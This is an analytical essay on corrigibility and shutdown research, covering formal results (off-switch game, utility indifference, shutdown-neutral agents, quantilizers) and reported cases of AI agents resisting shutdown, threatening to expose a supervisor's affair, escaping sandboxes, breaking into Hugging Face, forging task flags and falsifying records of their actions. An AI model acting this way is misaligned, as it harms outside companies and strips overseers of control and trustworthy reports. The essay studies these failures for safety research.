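If an agent maximises its chance of finishing a task, and it can't finish once somebody switches it off, it does better by its own measure if it stays on. This reason to expect resistance doesn't rely on counting. Thorstad's bank example shows that the inference would fail only if the agent's goal included something that outweighs the task, such as respect for its operators' decisions. Whether training reliably produces that respect is an empirical question.

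### Would an agent protect its goal?

People may want to change a system's goal while leaving it running. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to resist this as well, because an agent whose goal is changed will stop working towards the original one. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require this resistance.

Suppose an agent that makes paperclips could adopt the goal of making staples instead. Instrumental rationality requires the agent to take the necessary means to its current goals. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal.

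An obvious reply is that many agents would judge the whole future by their present goal. If such an agent wants as many paperclips as possible over all time, and expects 1,000 if it keeps its goal but 100 if it changes it, a standard expected-value calculation will reject the change. The disagreement is partly about what having a goal involves. An agent might work for a goal only while it has it, or it might already care how far that goal is achieved later.

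Southan and colleagues do not predict that AI systems will give up their goals, and engineers could certainly build one that judges the whole future by its current goal. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow also uses decision theory to test the thesis, assuming that an agent's desires are random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only a few convergent tendencies, but preserving current goals is one of them, along with keeping options open and leaving less of the future to chance. The timing problem is therefore a good reason not to treat goal preservation as a law of rationality, but it does not give designers a way to make a system accept correction.

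### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

One possible method is to make the system unsure of what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a game between a robot and a human in which the robot is considering a single action. The robot can bypass the human and act at once (for example, by disabling the off switch), switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off. Its objective is whatever the human values, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

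Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A human who always judges correctly would approve the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human knows something that it doesn't.

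Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if e, the human's error rate, is below one third. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8. If the human errs half the time, it is worth only 2, and the robot does better by ignoring them.

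The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* argues that even a robot that knew the human's values exactly could need an off switch, because the robot and the human may have different information about the world, and the robot could still make a disastrous choice. A robot can also be confident and wrong about the values themselves.

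Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot can lose its incentive to obey if its programmers mistakenly leave the true values out of the range of possibilities it considers. The standard analysis of the off-switch game doesn't allow for such mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the robot's action as a draw from a probability distribution that the human and the robot both know. A real robot's probabilities come from its designers and its training, and may be badly wrong.

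The off-switch game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. An agent that maximises a fixed proxy learns nothing about how to score higher when someone reaches for the switch, so it has no reason to consider the human's opinion. The game therefore offers a design for a different kind of agent and doesn't help control the kind Shimi fears.

### Can designers remove the incentive?

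Other researchers have tried to make agents accept shutdown even when their main goal gives them no reason to. Such a safety measure must also avoid making the agent seek shutdown, since the agent might then behave badly to get people to shut it down.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied what an agent learns from interruptions in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains on about half of all days, and the operator then stops the robot and brings it indoors. Suppose fetching earns 10 points a day and sorting earns 6. If the robot gets nothing on days when the operator interrupts it, fetching earns only 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. In trying to protect the robot from the rain, the operator has taught it to avoid situations that lead to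 interruptions.

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice afterwards. This assumption doesn't change when an operator temporarily takes over the agent's actions, so the interruptions don't bias the estimate. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next, including any that the operator forces on the agent, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give a modified version of Sarsa that doesn't learn to avoid them.

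"Safely Interruptible Agents" guarantees that the agent will eventually learn to act as if nobody were going to interrupt it. The agent must keep exploring, and some early interruptions must fail at random so that it can learn what happens without them. The result covers temporary interruptions and the habits an agent learns from them. It does not protect against an agent that already understands what its off switch does and plans to disable it. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

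*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, considers a proposal to give an agent that plans ahead two utility functions, one for its normal work and one that rewards it for shutting down. The second takes over if someone presses a button. If the agent expects 60 points from working and 10 from shutting down, it will try to stop people pressing the button. If it expects 100 points from shutting down, it will try to get them to press it.

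Utility indifference, an idea of Armstrong's, adds a correction to the shutdown score to make the two cases equal:

correction = expected work score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody presses

In the example, if shutdown is worth 10 points, the correction is 50. The agent then expects 60 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by changing the probability that someone does.

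But the agent now judges every plan by how well its work will go if nobody presses the button. Suppose a factory agent expects to make 100 paperclips in a good year and 20 in a bad one, and both are equally likely, so its expected score is 60. If it arranges for somebody to press the button in every bad year, only the good years count towards the work score, and its expected score rises to 100 without it making any extra paperclips. Calculating the correction from the causal effects of pressing the button can remove this incentive, but an indifferent agent still has no reason to repair a broken off switch, or to give one to any new machine it builds to help with its work. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to do both, and concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.

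### Agents without preferences about how long they run

Elliott Thornley explained why this kind of repair is so difficult in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed, even if they have to give up something they value to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. As one solution, Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, and building agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers three coins to two if both runs last an hour, but it has no preference between an hour-long run and a two-hour run, however many coins each contains.

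Suppose an agent will collect three coins if it runs for one hour and seven if it runs for two. There is a 90% chance that its operator will shut it down after the first hour. The agent can spend one coin to cut that chance to 10%.

| | Coins if it runs for one hour | Coins if it runs for two hours | Average number of coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown | 3 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Resists shutdown | 2 | 6 | 5.6 |

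An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it a higher average payoff. Thornley's agent instead compares runs of equal length. Resisting leaves it a coin worse off at both lengths, so it accepts shutdown. It won't pay to avoid shutdown or to cause it.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), by Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues, tests whether training can produce such agents, using simple agents in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins until the run ended, and could delay the end by pressing a button. With an ordinary reward, an agent learns to choose whichever run length lets it collect more coins. The experimenters instead rewarded each agent according to how close it came to the most coins it could have collected in a run of that length, and reduced the reward when it kept choosing the same length. The best strategy was then to choose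 the length at random and collect coins efficiently whatever the length. The agents learned to do both, and scored close to the maximum on the paper's measure of each.

These were tiny worlds in which every run had a clear length. Getting a language model to learn the same lack of preference and keep it in unfamiliar situations would be much harder. The proposal also depends on resistance worsening the agent's results. Suppose an agent can copy its files to a second server, which protects its work from a disk failure and also makes the agent harder to switch off. If the copy improves its results whether it runs for one hour or two, the agent has good reason to make it and no preference against people losing control of it.

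### Putting obedience first

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and, last, pursuing its task. The weights on the objectives are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. This works only if the reward for the task has an upper limit, because a large enough reward would otherwise outweigh the other objectives.

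Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives behaves corrigibly in a one-round version of the off-switch game, in which each player sees only part of the situation. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and can create copies of themselves. For these agents, he proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety failure when the objectives are slightly wrong and the planning is slightly imperfect. The limit depends on the size of these errors.

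Under this guarantee, much of the difficulty lies in learning the objectives accurately. An agent that has learned a poor measure of deference will give top priority to the wrong thing. Keeping the average error small may not prevent this, because a strong optimiser could seek out rare situations where the measure fails, as in Cross and colleagues' thin spike example.

Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can alter an agent in arbitrary ways, no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, and that is impossible. The result doesn't rule out checks over a limited period, and Nayebi describes a class of cases in which they are feasible. In those cases, an operator could hope to certify an agent for, say, its next thousand steps.

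### Does a bounded system need to be corrigible?

A reader of Bagiński and Shovelain's 2025 post asked whether their proposal was simply existing research on corrigibility under another name. Bagiński answered that they had in mind systems too weak to need full corrigibility. A corrigible superintelligence must keep accepting correction that it could prevent. An AI laboratory assistant that can't copy itself, manipulate its supervisors or break into other computers may have the same incentive to keep running, but has few ways to act on it.

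The reader replied that corrigibility researchers had also been thinking about limited systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Soares and Fallenstein worked, had looked for a simple utility function that would describe a corrigible agent and failed to find one. According to the reader, MIRI's main idea after that was to apply principles of corrigibility to a bounded AI. The AI would still have to be strong enough for a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to prevent others from building dangerous AI. Bagiński and Shovelain want bounded systems to provide ordinary benefits, such as new drugs, but the reader doubted that this would stop other developers from building something stronger.

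A system that can carry out a pivotal act needs a lot of optimising power, and its corrigibility has to withstand that power. A drug-discovery assistant may need much less, so an imperfect disposition to accept shutdown might be good enough. One reader thought the ideal would be an AI that reasons very well within a narrow domain but poorly about general problems, such as how to take over the world. The reader added that, with current understanding, it seems hard to build an AI with the narrow ability but not the general one.

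Bagiński and Shovelain think that in most situations, as a system grows more capable, it would become dangerous before people lost the ability to interrupt it reliably. If so, operators who misjudge the safe limit slightly could still stop the system. The post gives no measurements to support this, and its proposal for keeping control is mostly "standard cybersecurity". It also lists ways this could fail. A system might hide messages in ordinary-looking text, or plan in internal computations that nobody can read. Heavy use of reinforcement learning might also make its written reasoning unintelligible to the people who monitor it.

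Bounded AI relies on limiting what a system can do. Its developers have to know that the system couldn't disable its off switch, even with help from other software or a person it had persuaded, but they don't have to prove that its goals would never give it a reason to.

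## Do today's AI systems resist being stopped or exceed their limits?

Theorems about ideal agents can't settle how real systems behave. Since 2025, researchers have tested what language models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. In July 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits of two security tests and acted against real companies and people. Those incidents are evidence of how quickly operators notice and stop such behaviour.

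### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes Palisade's study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

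Before the researchers added an instruction to accept shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption.

An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

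Thorstad advises caution because this was one study of one task, and no model could have done significant harm. Most of the remaining problem came from Grok 4, and he thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a reasonable reading of how AI systems behave in general, but the exceptions matter more for interruptibility because people need to be able to stop every dangerous system.

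The experiment also made resistance unusually easy, because the shutdown program was on the computer where the model was working and the model could interfere with it. An operator could have stopped any of these models by ending the run from outside. The results are therefore evidence about a model's willingness to interfere, but provide little evidence about whether it could defeat a well-protected off switch.

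### Survival, persistence or confusion?

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for an explanation that didn't involve a wish to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports their version of Palisade's test, run mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next task, which triggered the shutdown. A model that first tried to save its work failed, even if it complied later. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

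| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

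These conditions help separate three explanations for resistance. If a model resists because it misunderstands what the user wants, clearer instructions should stop the resistance. If it understands but puts the task first, it might still resist after the clarification, but it should not resist shutdown once the task is done. A model that valued its own survival might resist even after finishing the task.

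The models in this study accepted shutdown in both situations, which best fits misunderstanding as the explanation. Gemini's written reasoning also supports this. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures without advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number that occurred despite a warning.

But Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for its behaviour, because it resisted two times out of three even after being told to accept shutdown at the task's expense. It may have put the task first. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than its own wording in its version of the test. The researchers concluded that behaviour in this test depends too heavily on wording to measure a mild preference for survival, though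 they didn't rule one out.

A perfect score also has a margin of error. A model that complies in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if there were only 500 runs. At 0.3%, if a company shut down a million agents, about 3,000 would resist.

A reader of the post argued that the results were still worrying because the model does work out that staying on would help it finish, and complies only because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, and the reader expected more training on long tasks to strengthen such reasoning. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that this experiment is no longer evidence for the latter. The reader answered that the reasoning is the same, and that a more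 capable model would apply it more widely.

If a model resists shutdown only to protect its current task, the operator can safely shut it down once the task is finished, or tell it beforehand which instruction comes first. Neither method would be reliable if staying on were itself the model's goal. In an emergency, though, the operator can't wait for the task to end, so a model that puts its task first is a problem whether or not it also aims to survive.

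Later studies haven't settled the question of motive. A one-week replication published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, concluded that apparent alignment failures can have mundane causes. It proposed testing whether resistance returns when the task is more urgent or the shutdown looks like a system fault. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) had a very small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios, and cautions that choosing "KEEP" doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

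Some other staged tests are harder to explain as confusion. Thorstad describes one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* collects cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. A model's pursuit of its own task doesn't obviously explain this. But experimenters designed these situations to bring out such behaviour, and a model may infer this, so how often the behaviour occurs in these tests is a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary use.

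### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models exceeded their limits during a test of their hacking skills, not their obedience. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents found a way to communicate through a shared service that supplied them with software. They also reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

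OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

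Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They kept going because they had read that a scorer would also check how they got the flags. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, although OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they continued for days, which had no effect on their scores.

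This resembles Shimi's paperclip example, in which a system with a fixed target keeps working to make success more certain. However, it isn't a clean test of runaway optimisation, because these agents treated the task as unfinished. A clean test would give a system a target it could verify it had met, such as a quantity to hold steady, and observe whether it stopped there. The agents' behaviour does show that a limited goal may not limit a system's effort if the system can't detect when it has reached the goal.

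Ambiguous instructions explain less here than in the maths experiment. According to METR, the task instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw. Some agents recognised a limit but did not respect it. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but went on to mention its goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated over causing unauthorised harm until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

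Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common as the run went on. Training had then reinforced the behaviour. This is consistent with the reader's prediction about longer training, but it is evidence about cheating on tasks, not about avoiding shutdown.

The test conditions also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. The agents sometimes made errors that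 the investigators took a while to catch, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

### How the attack ended

People had several chances to intervene before Hugging Face was involved. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

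The off switch would presumably have worked on 27 June, but the staff didn't understand what they were looking at well enough to use it. Shimi expected this to be one way people would lose the ability to interrupt an optimiser.

In early July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which erased their messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. Erasing the messages did not remove the model's tendency to look for such channels.

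The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. The agents first ran their own code on the company's servers on the afternoon of 11 July, and by early the next morning they had compromised much more of its infrastructure. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an external process probably ended their runs, but did not confirm this. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the stop is unlikely to have been a response to it.

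Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some reacted mildly. One decided to wait, and another told the others that its credential no longer worked. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model. Meanwhile, agents at OpenAI had turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

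OpenAI received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the evaluations that day. On 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the public learned who was responsible five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

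OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different. Monitoring is also a weaker safeguard if the system being watched can alter what its supervisors see. Many agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

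### Tests on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed as a result, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

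These agents had not escaped, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' filters, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also explains. Nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task, which made it falsely appear impossible to complete by legitimate means. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

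Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures support only rough conclusions because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single agent's sustained effort. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents besides these two, across all the major AI companies.

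On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic, and within an hour AISI staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it had continued for up to three days before anyone noticed. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the agents reaching the internet on 8 July and the alert that led staff to stop them.

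In both cases, people took far longer to notice the behaviour than to stop it. Bagiński and Shovelain's second protection works only if people notice harmful effects before they become unacceptable. At Hugging Face, the agents spread through much of the company's infrastructure in less than a day, so an off switch that worked within an hour would have been fast enough if an alarm had sounded at the start. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, so that there is no delay while a person decides. Both measures depend on a monitor recognising the behaviour.

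## Can the strength of optimisation be limited?

An obvious way to restrain an optimiser is to give it a target that is easy to meet. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 95% chance of making a million paperclips this year. Renting a factory and seizing the country's steel industry would both pass. The threshold gives the agent no reason to prefer the factory, so its choice depends on how it searches. A target like Shimi's, which fixes only the number of paperclips, is worse because it doesn't limit how certain the agent tries to be of reaching that number.

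A satisficer might also build a more dangerous system, a maximiser, to do its job, since maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, discusses this objection. A safer rule would have to favour ordinary plans over extreme ones, and most proposals for limiting optimisation try to add such a preference.

### Staying close to a harmless baseline

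Besides their theorem on the information a safe objective needs, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". It describes an agent that weighs its proxy reward against closeness to a baseline. The baseline is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The agent assigns probabilities to policies so as to maximise

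pressure × expected proxy reward − distance from the baseline

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's probabilities and the baseline's. At zero pressure, the agent copies the baseline. At higher pressure, it multiplies each policy's baseline probability by e^(pressure × proxy reward) and rescales the results so they add up to one.

For example, suppose the baseline contains 1,000 equally likely policies. Of these, 899 are ordinary and score 0 on both proxy reward and true value. Another 100 are useful and score 1 on both. The last is an exploit, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true value of −1.

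| Pressure | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 6.3% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 18% | 74% | 2.39 | −0.55 |

Moderate optimisation pressure helps because useful policies are 100 times as common as the exploit, but as the pressure grows, the exploit's higher score eventually outweighs its rarity and optimisation does harm.

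According to the theorem, however little the designer can convey about the true reward, optimising some proxy at some positive pressure will beat the baseline on average, provided only that some baseline policies may really be better than others. Marklund and colleagues prove this by constructing a proxy from a tiny fraction of the true reward plus independent random noise. At very low pressure the noise averages out, and the small amount of real information still shifts the agent towards better policies.

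This example shows only that a poor proxy can be useful. If the exploit had a true value of −40, the baseline's average true value would still be 0.06, but any optimisation pressure would lower it. Gentle optimisation helps only if proxy reward and true value are positively correlated across the baseline, and one sufficiently bad policy can reverse that correlation.

The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find the right pressure either. As the pressure rises from 1.5 to 2, the average proxy reward nearly doubles while the true value falls by a third, so someone watching only the proxy would think the system was improving. The safe range also depends on details that the designer may not know. If the exploit had a proxy reward of 5 instead of 3, a pressure of 1 would give a true value of 0.09, slightly worse than no optimisation.

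Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this turning point in advance. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity to limit how far it can be optimised. With either method, the designer still doesn't know how large the margin should be.

Designers could instead raise the pressure gradually and check the real results. In the original example, 200 trial runs at a pressure of 1 would have about a 97% chance of including the exploit. That is a sensible way to find a bug in a video game, but if the exploit is a national blackout, finding it this way would mean causing the blackout. Designers can therefore find the turning point by trial and error only where people recognise the harm and can recover from it.

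Marklund and colleagues note that companies often use similar restraints when training language models with reinforcement learning, either keeping the model close to its original version or stopping the training early. The distance from the baseline also measures the amount of optimisation, which Shimi left undefined. That distance is about 0.56 bits at the best pressure in the table.

But that number measures how unusual the agent's choices are on average, so the distance can be small even when a rare event has become much more likely. Raising the probability of one disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.12 bits. This is how the useless high-reward policies in Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors can stay extremely close to the baseline.

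### Choosing at random from the best actions

Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, separately limits how much each action's probability can rise above a baseline. The designer chooses the baseline distribution of actions, for example by weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top 1% of the distribution, and picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

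Since the agent keeps one hundredth of the distribution, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was. If people would cause a certain disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer will cause it at most once in 10,000. This holds even if the disaster gets the highest possible score and the designer never thought of it. The expected harm is also at most 100 times the baseline's. MIRI reports that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

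In the example with 1,000 policies, keeping the top 10% leaves the exploit and 99 useful policies, with an average true value of 0.98. Keeping the top 1% leaves the exploit and nine useful policies, with an average of 0.8. Both are much better than the 0.25 available from exponential weighting. Even if the exploit is worth −40, keeping the top 10% gives an average of 0.59. But the top 1% then averages −3.1, so the designer still has to choose the fraction well.

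A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser, provided that people would rarely build one. The same reasoning applies to perverse solutions. An AI system told to reduce cancer deaths might score well by making another fatal disease more common, but people would almost never propose this, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. He divides the true value of an action into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only lower the value, then

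average true value ≥ average proxy reward − (average hidden cost of the baseline / fraction kept)

Suppose people average 5 on the proxy, with an average hidden harm of 0.1. If the top 10% of their actions average 8, a quantilizer choosing among them does at most 1 point of hidden harm on average, so it is guaranteed to average at least 8 − 1 = 7. If it chooses among the top 1%, which average 9, the hidden harm could average as much as 10, and the guarantee drops to 9 − 10 = −1.

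The guarantee no longer holds if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Large hidden benefits in some human actions could then cancel out large hidden harms in others, so the average harm would look small, but a quantilizer might select mainly the harmful actions. Carey proves that only exact imitation has a guarantee in this case. The case may well apply to an AI system whose actions could have far-reaching effects, good or bad.

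He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the baseline. In the first, a car had to cross a finish line, but its proxy reward was for moving right, so an ordinary optimiser parked the car on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot's proxy reward was for leaning forward, and the optimiser made it lean until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

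The quantilizers beat the optimisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only when they kept the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These results support staying close to human behaviour more strongly than they support selecting the best demonstrations. Carey points out that the programs learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer.

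### Long tasks, bad baselines and ambitious goals

A quantilizer's guarantee covers a single choice, but agents make many. Suppose an AI trader picks from the top 1% of possible trades each day, and three unusual trades in a row would crash the market. A human trader would make an unusual trade one day in a hundred, so the chance of three in a row is one in a million. If the proxy ranks the unusual trades highest, the AI trader makes one every day and the crash is certain. Over three days, the multiplier grows from 100 to 100 × 100 × 100.

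The designer could instead apply the rule once, to the trader's whole plan for the year. The multiplier would stay at 100, but the same small amount of selection would have to improve a year's trading rather than a day's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions with an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. The market crash breaks that assumption, because the harm comes from the combination of trades.

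The guarantee also depends on how safe the baseline is. If people would cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, choosing from the top 1% of their actions could cause it once in 100. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the baseline, by asking it what a good person would do to accomplish a task. The model might imitate a person who only thinks they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the answers more useful, but it also makes a harmful answer more likely to work. With enough samples, the model might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist.

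According to the essay, ordinary human answers are very unlikely to lead to a takeover of the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If people would find a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs to choose from roughly the top millionth of answers to find it reliably. Its expected harm could then be up to a million times that of ordinary human attempts. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that people can already do fairly well, and offers much weaker protection on the superhuman tasks that make powerful AI attractive.

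The computing power required also rises. To find one answer in the top 1%, a developer needs about 100 samples, and halving that fraction doubles the number. The essay concludes that a larger model with more training would probably be a better use of the computing power.

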